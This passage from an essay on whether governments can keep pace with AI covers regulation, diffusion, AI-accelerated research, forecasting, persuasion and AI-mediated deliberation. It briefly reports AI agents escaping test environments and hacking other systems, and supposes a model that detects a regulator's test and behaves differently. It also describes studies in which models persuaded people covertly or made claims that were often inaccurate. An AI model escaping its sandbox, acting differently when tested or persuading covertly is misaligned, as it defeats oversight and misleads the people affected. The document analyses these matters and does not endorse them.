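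The rules for general-purpose models have moved faster, but the Commission still could not enforce them until 63 months after its first proposal. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

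The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption applies to such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission's strong powers may not cover an important source of danger.

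American federal policy on AI has changed quickly, but it has also reversed direction. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An executive order avoids the delays of legislation, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly.

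Congress has acted faster on a narrow problem. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The victims were identifiable and the harm was easy to understand. More general rules have caused a conflict between the federal government and the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

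The states have moved at different speeds. California's governor vetoed a broad AI safety bill in September 2024. Legislators introduced a narrower one in January 2025, and he signed it that September. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in May 2024, then postponed its effective date.

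Companies have moved faster than most legislatures, but they mostly write their own rules. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models in 2025. Most such measures were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them law. A company can revise a voluntary plan as soon as it learns something new or finds the plan inconvenient.

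Counting laws and policies reveals little about whether they would work in an unfamiliar case. In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) tested how well the policies of five universities in Western Australia would handle such cases. He collected 133 public documents and wrote 15 scenarios. For each of the 75 combinations of university and scenario, he asked whether the documents gave somebody the authority, criteria and procedure to reach a decision that others could review.

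Within each group of three scenarios, AI acted with increasing independence. In one group, an AI system first helps a student privately during a lecture, then attends in the student's place, and finally represents the student in an appeal. The documents offered a usable way to decide 16 of the 25 cases in which AI only assisted someone. That number fell to four when a person delegated a task to AI, and to zero when AI acted with little supervision.

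In 50 of the 75 cases, the documents named somebody who might be responsible but lacked adequate criteria or a procedure for deciding responsibility. The universities did best on assessment, where they already had rules about who had written a piece of work. At four of the five universities, those rules could still deal with a student who delegated an assignment to AI.

Poudyal coded every case alone, using a strict method in which one missing element could leave a case unresolved. He studied documents rather than decisions, and sensible staff might have improvised an answer where the documents gave none. Five universities also can't represent institutions in general. The pattern is still informative, because the universities plainly had AI policies and their documents hardly contradicted one another, yet their rules stopped working when AI began to act for people.

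### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions will probably have much more time to adapt than MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. It distinguishes the invention of AI methods from their use in products and from changes in how people and organisations work. The last two can be slow even when invention is rapid.

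Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electric power. Factory owners gained little at first when they replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around many small motors and retrained their workers, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where errors are dangerous. A hospital, for example, has to test a diagnostic system, decide who is liable for its mistakes and persuade doctors to trust it. On this view, institutions help set the pace at which AI changes society.

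Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. In some countries more than half the population used it, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10 per cent.

People can start using a chatbot within minutes on a phone they already own, but reorganising a hospital takes much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, yet it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Governments face further obstacles. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) draws on earlier research to argue that public bodies benefit from AI only when they also change their routines, data practices and lines of responsibility.

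Even at AI companies, AI performs better on tests than at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from METR's work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These companies have the expertise and the motive to adopt AI quickly, so the difference is good evidence that real work contains obstacles the tests leave out.

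In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) proposes a rough test of whether AI is following the pattern of earlier technologies. It is if law, education and labour markets adapt within years, but probably isn't if AI overwhelms them within months. Since 2021, lawmakers have been slow but ordinary government has continued, which fits the first description better. Makrehchi also says that societies absorbed every earlier disruption into new institutions, but that is weaker evidence because of survivorship bias.

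Slow diffusion gives governments time to deal with harms that grow as more people use AI, such as job losses or unfair decisions about welfare. It gives much less protection against harms that a few users, or the developer alone, can cause. The agents that hacked other systems during tests didn't need wide adoption to do so. A criminal group with a capable model doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI either.

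Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use AI too, for example to find and repair weaknesses in software before attackers exploit them. Well-equipped companies may manage this, but the obstacles that delay a hospital's adoption of AI also delay its defences, and attackers are not bound by procurement rules. Slow diffusion could therefore make the pacing problem worse for this kind of danger.

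### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI progress is accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports its main result, which is that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, according to an internal index of capabilities.

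*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guessed AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check these figures properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

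Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues that doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Progress comes from both more computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for total progress to double.

Finding better methods also takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two inputs matter equally, so that the rate at which methods improve, *R*, depends on labour *L* and experimental computing power *C* as follows:

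$$R \propto L^{1/2} C^{1/2}$$

With *C* unchanged, doubling *R* requires four times as much effective labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra arrives at roughly ten times as much labour. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported informally, though people can easily misjudge their own productivity. A smaller gain would be enough if labour mattered more than computing power. Under the same formula, a huge increase in AI labour could produce only a modest increase in progress while computing power for experiments remained scarce.

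Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). But the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant acceleration, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's senior executives, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile fully, but AI could help a laboratory release models sooner without making the underlying index rise faster. The October report is better evidence about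 the size of the effect, at least up to October, because it rests on measurements rather than an executive's judgement.

METR's tests of judgement also had mixed results. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But METR judged newer models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Lifland and colleagues now think AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. The most optimistic of them about AI's progress had previously given an even chance of this happening before 2029. The revised forecast depends heavily on a single company's recent acceleration continuing, so it is much less certain than the acceleration itself.

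Twice the normal rate of AI progress at one company is far less than ten times the normal rate of technological progress in general, but it would still matter to legislators. If AI progress doubled in speed everywhere, AI would advance as much in the 40 months it took to pass a law as it previously would have in 80. The evidence from Anthropic makes MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument more plausible than it was in 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor can still point out that faster research does not make hospitals reorganise any sooner.

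### When slowness is a safeguard

Delay can improve a law if people learn something while they wait. If the EU had passed the AI Act within a year of the 2021 proposal, before ChatGPT appeared, the law might have needed an early amendment to cover general-purpose models. If New York had quickly adopted Edison's proposed ban on alternating current, the city would have lost the more useful form of electricity. In both cases people learned something important about the technology during the delay, though legislators had not planned it that way.

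In the month before the 2020 vaccine meeting, government scientists had to check the trial data, which was worth waiting for. Other delays add little knowledge. A notice period can still be valuable because it lets outsiders prepare objections. But a rule that sets the same minimum notice for every meeting can lead to deaths during an epidemic, and a shorter period might give critics nearly as much chance to speak.

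Slowness is most valuable when a government wants powers that it might not give back. The German parliament took one day, 23 March 1933, to debate and pass the law that let Hitler rule by decree. Communist deputies were shut out, and Nazi stormtroopers were in the building. A compulsory delay might not have stopped him, but emergency laws are easier to abuse when opponents have no time to organise.

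A check on power, by contrast, may have to work quickly. When South Korea's president declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, some members of the National Assembly climbed fences to get into the building. Within about three hours, the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to demand that he lift martial law. The constitution already gave it the power to do this, so members didn't need to design a remedy during the emergency.

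Legislators could do the same for AI by deciding slowly which powers a regulator should have, then letting it use them quickly within fixed limits. The AI Act partly does this by letting the Commission update the threshold of computing power above which stricter duties apply to general-purpose models. Xavier proposes going further, with predetermined triggers that would automatically start an independent review or suspend a system, and a review of the rules every three or six months. He has not tested the proposal.

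Such triggers would shorten the time between a warning and a response, but they depend on accurate warnings. A regulator that relied on a laboratory test could fail to act if a model detected the test and behaved differently. It could also suspend a useful system because the test was badly designed. Regulators would therefore need reports of real incidents as well as test results, and developers would need a quick way to appeal.

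## Could AI help governments and citizens understand more?

Regulators can act quickly only if they are warned of a danger in time, and AI could improve those warnings. It could also help citizens judge what their government is doing. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, makes a broad and hopeful case for this in *Building Political Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay from Free Systems, the research lab he founded. He uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions see reality more clearly, understand trade-offs, contest power and act more effectively. He says he does not mean a system that magically solves politics.

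### From cheap books to cheap analysis

Hall starts with the French mathematician Condorcet, who during the Revolution traced the Enlightenment and modern democracy back to printing, because it made any work cheap to copy. Hall argues that AI makes both information and intelligence cheap. A town's published budget is of little use to a resident who can't read accounts, but an AI system can find the relevant page, analyse it and explain what it means for the local school.

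Hall acknowledges that printing also brought propaganda and war, and that Europe took roughly two centuries to work through the disruption. He thinks we probably don't have that long with AI. He also notes that many towns had their own presses, whereas a few large companies run the leading AI models and can alter them remotely.

Hall divides the work into three layers. In the information layer, AI makes voters and officials better informed. He cites a study of American newspapers by James Snyder and David Strömberg, which found that more intensive coverage led to better-informed voters, less partisan voting and harder-working legislators. In the representation layer, each citizen has an AI delegate that follows council and school board meetings, claims benefits, comments on proposed regulations and suggests how to vote. The governance layer, which Hall considers the hardest and most speculative,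 consists of rules to make the companies that run these tools answer to the public.

Hall accepts that many political problems come from conflicts of values "that no amount of intelligence can undo". Two people could agree exactly how many jobs a carbon tax would cost and how much warming it would prevent, and still vote on opposite sides. (Whether AI could help them reach a compromise is the subject of the next section.)

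### How advice might have changed the pandemic

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for his detailed scenarios of life with superhuman AI, uses the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he describes what trusted AI advisers might have changed at each stage.

AI systems could have made the case for preventing pandemics years before COVID-19. Shulman puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than 10 trillion dollars, and thinks it would have been worth spending 100 billion dollars a year to prevent such a pandemic. On those figures, the spending breaks even if it removes a yearly risk of 1 per cent. Some of the money would have paid for surveillance networks that could recognise an unfamiliar virus in the first patients in Wuhan.

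Local officials in China may have held back bad news about the outbreak to protect their careers. In Shulman's scenario, AI systems read the scattered reports and tell China's leaders how likely the outbreak is to get out of control. The local officials receive the same advice and can defend themselves by saying they followed it. Other governments can then stop flights and trace contacts while containment is still possible, and AI tells them whether their tracing is good enough.

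The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out a faulty COVID-19 test while federal rules kept other laboratories from using their own. Shulman imagines the president overruling the agency after an AI adviser he trusts explains how the delay in testing will harm the country and his chances of re-election.

Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, paid for mass production before the trials had finished. Shulman thinks the government should have spent at least ten times as much on it, and that European governments lost 10 or 100 dollars for every dollar they saved by haggling over vaccine prices. He thinks AI advisers would have recommended challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, and pointed out every office where a decision was waiting. Later they would have helped governments judge how school closures affected learning, and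 given people who distrusted vaccines accurate information from a source that shared their politics.

Much of this advice was available from people in 2020. Shulman says the people who understood vaccines best were more likely to believe they could arrive quickly. In his account, AI would help mainly by making good advice harder to ignore. Ministers can expect blame for buying a vaccine that fails, but they often escape it when they buy too little. If everyone could see what a trusted AI system recommended, ministers would also risk blame for ignoring it.

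The account also benefits from hindsight. Nobody knew in early 2020 which vaccines would work, so even an excellent adviser could have offered only probabilities. The adviser's value would have depended on the accuracy of those probabilities, which researchers can now test fairly well.

### How well AI forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' political and economic predictions for two decades and found in 2005 that the experts did little better than chance. He later identified a small group who did much better, whom he called superforecasters. AI forecasts are now usually compared with theirs.

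ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, asks AI systems about events that haven't happened yet. Its index runs from 0 to 100, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that an uninformed guess scores 50. The index is calculated from the Brier score *B*, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't):

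$$\text{Index} = 100\,(1 - \sqrt{B})$$

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores as of the autumn. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and general language models without special tuning a little over 61. A forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9 per cent to each of a series of events that all then happened, which is much better than guessing but far from certainty. Converting the scores back into Brier scores shows that superforecasters' average squared error is about 30 per cent smaller than ordinary people's.

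The comparison with superforecasters has a serious weakness. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and today's AI systems answer different ones, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It describes several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters but does not call them better.

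Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes even that. Its *Not So Fast* objects that some questions the benchmark takes from forecasting platforms, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, need data more than judgement. A superforecaster surveyed in the company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by luck.

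A contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline, because people and AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question against the professionals |
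|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is effectively a tie. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points per question, so it matters a great deal which bot a government consults. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament in August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he wrote that language models could not compete with the best people.

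The best AI systems are about as good as the best human forecasters at answering well-defined questions, and they are much cheaper. Hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). A health ministry could instead ask an AI system about hundreds of possible outbreaks every morning.

### What would happen if we did this?

A minister usually wants to know what a policy would change, which is harder to predict than what will happen. Suppose a government is considering closing schools during an epidemic. Mild and severe outbreaks are equally likely, and the government would close schools in 90 per cent of severe outbreaks and 10 per cent of mild ones. The invented figures below show the chance that hospitals run out of beds.

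| Outbreak | Schools open | Schools closed |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 5% |
| Severe | 60% | 40% |
| Average, given when the government would act | 15% | 36.5% |

Closing schools reduces the danger in both kinds of outbreak. But a perfectly accurate forecaster would put the chance of a bed shortage at 36.5 per cent if schools closed and 15 per cent if they stayed open, because a closure is itself a sign that the outbreak is severe. A careless minister could conclude from these forecasts that closures cause shortages.

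Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year ago on conditional questions (what will happen *if* something else does), and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers at the institute think AI has improved since then but is still behind the best superforecasters. Causal questions are harder to score, because nobody can observe the results of a policy that a government didn't choose. The institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

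Forecasters have also done badly on AI progress, which a government preparing for advanced AI would need help predicting. According to Alexander, superforecasters and leading AI systems have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it then solved one.

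### Conversations that inform and persuade

Hall's information layer depends on what people take away from talking to AI. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) examines this with participants in the United States and India, who discussed subjects such as crime, air quality and unemployment with a chatbot. The researchers measured knowledge and confidence separately before and after each conversation. This is sensible because a fluent chatbot could make people more confident without teaching them anything. They conclude that a learner's engagement and sense of competence matter more than the chatbot's explanations. If so, better answers alone may do little for citizens who aren't interested.

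Researchers know more about persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. The researchers told 19 language models to argue for a particular side on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, talked to one of the models for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

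On average, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a short message written by one. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, one of the models, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

Models were most persuasive when they used facts and evidence. Telling them to concentrate on information made them 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling them to be persuasive. Telling them to appeal to participants' moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. However, the evidence became less reliable as the models used more of it. In one test, 78 per cent of GPT-4o's claims were accurate under other instructions, but only 62 per cent were accurate when it was told to concentrate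 on information. This makes the result less encouraging than it might otherwise be for anyone who hopes that citizens respond to evidence.

Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions:

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Change among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
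| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and between six and seven in the most persuasive kind. Few people could check that many while talking.

The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy may not be inevitable. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. After they accounted for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate claims made messages more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, so an honest system that checked its facts might be just as persuasive. But a developer or campaign that rewards a model only for changing minds has no reason to make it check its facts.

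The studies behind these effects used paid volunteers and models from 2025 or earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding conversations about politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found political content in only 3 to 4 per cent of chats in two large collections, mostly requests for help with practical tasks. The share was higher in countries with more restricted media and internet access, where AI may replace sources that are hard to reach.

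Still, AI can influence what people do as well as what they tell a survey. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested this with real British petitions. Researchers told leading models to get participants to sign without revealing that aim, while a control group discussed neutral subjects such as recycling. The persuasive conversations led more people to sign.

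The techniques also work with small models. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. With its help, a small model that anyone can download moved opinion by about 9 points, up from about 6. That was at least as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at the largest companies would not stop a campaign that ran its own model.

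### When political advice goes wrong

AI can mislead voters even when nobody intends it to. Hall's lab asked leading models how people in Japan should vote, and Hall says in an interview that every model told left-of-centre voters to support the Japanese Communist Party (*A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, Gilson, 2026). The major Japanese news organisations had blocked AI models from reading their articles over copyright and money, while the party's century-old newspaper had an open archive. The models apparently relied on the sources they could reach.

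Hall also tested AI as an adviser on shareholder votes, in which investors decide on proposals about how a company should be run. The AI's recommendations matched those of professional advisers quite well. But small changes to a proposal's wording could easily reverse the recommendations, even when the substance stayed the same. If citizens relied on such advice in a referendum, whoever wrote the question could look for wording that produced the advice they wanted.

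An AI delegate would also have to keep representing the same views over months of work. Hall's lab gave some agents repetitive, thankless tasks and treated others more kindly. The overworked agents were more likely to express Marxist complaints, and their notes passed these attitudes on to later agents. Hall suspects that the tasks prompted the agents to imitate disgruntled workers whose online posts were in their training data, and he doesn't take the complaints as a sign of consciousness.

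The lab has not yet shown that the change in attitude affects an agent's work. The shareholder experiment is more worrying for now, because its recommendations changed. Hall regards all these failures as design problems and wants to work on them where mistakes do little harm, such as in school board meetings. Better access to news might well fix the Japanese advice. Sensitivity to wording will be harder to fix, because people will keep searching for new phrasings that work.

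### Knowing what matters

Even an adviser without these faults could forecast well but judge poorly what matters, like the imaginary health agency that predicted a virus accurately but gave little thought to children who would miss school. A government has to decide which questions to ask a forecaster and how much weight to give each answer.

Part of this is a matter of values, as Hall says, but part is skill, and the evidence on AI's skill here is less favourable than its forecasting scores. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marked the results as it would an employee's. In October the two leading models averaged 65 per cent.

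*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the next round, from November. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

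Epoch AI is one small organisation, and it graded the work by its own standards. Two of the models matched a hired contractor at analysing a data centre. Still, a minister's adviser, much like a researcher, has to read a mass of material and report the few facts that should change a decision. An AI adviser that forecasts as well as a superforecaster but can't identify which of its forecasts matter would need a capable person to direct it.

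People can also learn by making forecasts themselves. Harford compares relying on AI forecasts to having AI write an essay, which may be excellent but doesn't give the person who asked for it the experience of thinking it through. He cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. A cabinet that received perfect probabilities from AI would miss this benefit, though ministers could make their own estimates before comparing them with the AI's.

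### Would leaders listen?

Alexander remarks that it is hard to convince politicians to take forecasts seriously. One reason may be that good forecasts often look wrong. Suppose an adviser gives each of twenty outbreaks a 5 per cent chance of becoming a pandemic that would cost 10 trillion dollars. Each warning justifies spending up to 500 billion dollars on a measure certain to prevent the pandemic. But if the adviser is right about the odds, about nineteen of the outbreaks will fade on their own, and voters may remember them as expensive false alarms.

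Shulman expects leaders to listen because they want to stay in power. They could have their allies build or audit the AI, giving them more reason to trust it. His vaccine example works because Donald Trump wanted a vaccine before the 2020 election and the public needed one quickly. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, raised the possibility that the opposition would have asked its own AI advisers how to slow the vaccine down. Good advice makes politicians more effective whatever their aims, and Bertrand Russell saw the same problem with science a century ago.

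In reply, Shulman argues that most people would be horrified by deliberate sabotage if they could recognise it. AI could help them to do so, and to distinguish a natural disaster from a government's poor response to one. He thinks it would make an enormous difference if even 5 per cent of voters took such assessments seriously and switched sides because of them. That is plausible in a close election. But it means that the remedy for badly motivated leaders depends on voters having an adviser they can trust. (Even a leader who accepts good advice may be unable to carry it out, which is a matter for a later section.)

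### Telling advice from manipulation

A voter can't judge an AI adviser by how well informed it seems, because the most persuasive systems in the British experiments also gave many facts. In Shulman's example, someone asks ChatGPT how to regulate the company that made it, and it recommends rules that favour the company. The user has good reason to be suspicious, though the advice might still be right.

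Warnings gave people some protection against AI persuasion in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). Some participants read a general warning before a model tried to change their views, while others read nothing. One study also told a third group about the particular motives of the model they were about to talk to. Ideally, people would become harder to mislead but remain willing to learn, since someone who resists all persuasion will also resist an honest adviser with good evidence. The researchers also asked participants how much they trusted AI in general, which is a useful check on whether the warnings made them more distrustful overall.

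A public record of past forecasts is a better guide, because it rewards accuracy and anyone can inspect it. It works best for questions that have a clear answer within months. It is of little help in judging advice on which party to support. A system could also forecast inflation accurately for years and still mislead people about one election.

Outsiders could also inspect the systems directly. In *Import AI 451* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discusses Hall's essay and calls for developers to invest in tools for understanding and overseeing their models, and for governments to set up transparency rules and standard ways for outsiders to collect data from the companies. With that access, an independent group could ask a model the same political question in a thousand wordings and publish how often the answer changed, which an individual voter could not do alone.

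People may not want an honest adviser. Shulman points out that almost nobody would buy a service that openly promised propaganda, but many people choose news that supports their side. He thinks some would ask AI to protect their religious or political commitments, and that it could do so by gradually shaping what they read and whom they talk to. His best guess is still that AI will greatly improve public understanding. Experiments so far support this only in part, since they show that models can supply both accurate information and convincing errors.

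Competition between AI companies could help, because voters can compare the answers of rival systems. But this works only if the systems don't make the same mistakes. A left-of-centre voter in Japan who checked one model's recommendation against another's would have been given the same party by both, because the same newspapers had blocked both models.

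## Could AI help people with conflicting aims reach agreement?

People can agree on every fact and still be unable to make a collective choice. Suppose a town can afford one new project, and its three councillors rank the options as follows:

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Clinic | Library | Pool |
| Ben | Library | Pool | Clinic |
| Cara | Pool | Clinic | Library |

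Ana and Cara prefer the clinic to the library, Ana and Ben prefer the library to the pool, and Ben and Cara prefer the pool to the clinic. Whatever the council picks, two of the three councillors would rather have one of the other projects. Even a perfect forecast of what each project would achieve might not help, because the councillors may want different things.

Condorcet, the French mathematician whom Hall quotes on printing, described this kind of cycle in 1785. Such a cycle gives a lot of power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the council votes on two projects and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the chair can make any of the three win by saving it for last.

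In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking, and proved that no such rule can meet three modest conditions. First, if everyone ranks one option above another, the collective ranking must do the same. Second, the collective order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Third, no single person may dictate the result. A points system, for example, always gives a ranking but breaks the second condition, because a councillor who moves the pool up or down her list can change whether the clinic beats the library, even if she still ranks those two in the same order.

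Arrow's proof is central to social choice theory, the study of how to combine possibly conflicting preferences into a compromise (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026, *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*). The theorem means that no rule works for every set of rankings, but most sets cause no problem. If each of three councillors picked one of the six possible rankings at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6 per cent, would produce a cycle.

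Many real disagreements are also over options that can be ordered along a line. Suppose the choice is between closing schools for two months, for two weeks or not at all, and everyone prefers the options closer to their own favourite. Majority voting then can't produce a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite wins. Some voting rules are better than others, even though each breaks at least one of Arrow's conditions. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from the Swiss city of Aarau and elsewhere that fairer voting methods produce more winners and represent voters better.

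Arrow also took the options and the rankings as given, and the rules he studied ignore how strongly people feel. But a real councillor could propose a clinic with a reading room, persuade a colleague to change her mind, or promise to support the library next year in return for the clinic now. Researchers hope that AI can make such solutions easier to find.

### The Habermas Machine

The United States took about 20 years to rewrite its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, experts and advocates argued over hard trade-offs, and doctors and patient groups praised the result. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* to show what public deliberation can achieve and how slow it can be.

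The best-known attempt to speed up deliberation is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
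2. A language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines these predicted rankings as if it were counting votes, and shows the group the leading drafts.
4. The participants rank those drafts themselves and write private criticisms of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements that take account of the criticisms. The participants rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

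The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. The voting rule picks a winner even when the rankings form a cycle, and near-identical drafts don't split the vote. To do this, it gives up Arrow's condition that the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a randomly chosen participant who received some training and was promised a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Its statements were about 20 words longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. The machine therefore did modestly better than amateurs, but the experiments did not compare it with professional mediators.

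The round of criticism helped. Across three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement 64 to 68 per cent of the time. In a further experiment, people who had written criticisms ranked statements that used them above statements from a version of the system that wasn't given them, which suggests that participants weren't just rewarding their own effort.

Participants' own views also converged. The researchers measured agreement as the difference in size between the two sides, so a group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, which means about four people in a hundred crossed to the larger side if nobody was neutral. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions showed no such change. But in an exploratory analysis, views converged similarly when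 the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from any mediator who consults people privately.

Minorities made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and Tessler and colleagues estimate that their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the machine's first statements and 36 per cent in its revised ones. Even so, people's views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

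Finally, 200 people who matched the British population on age, ethnicity, region and other characteristics met online for three one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't change. The participants heard no expert witnesses and the machine doesn't check facts, so it could have written an eloquent statement of a false belief that a group shared.

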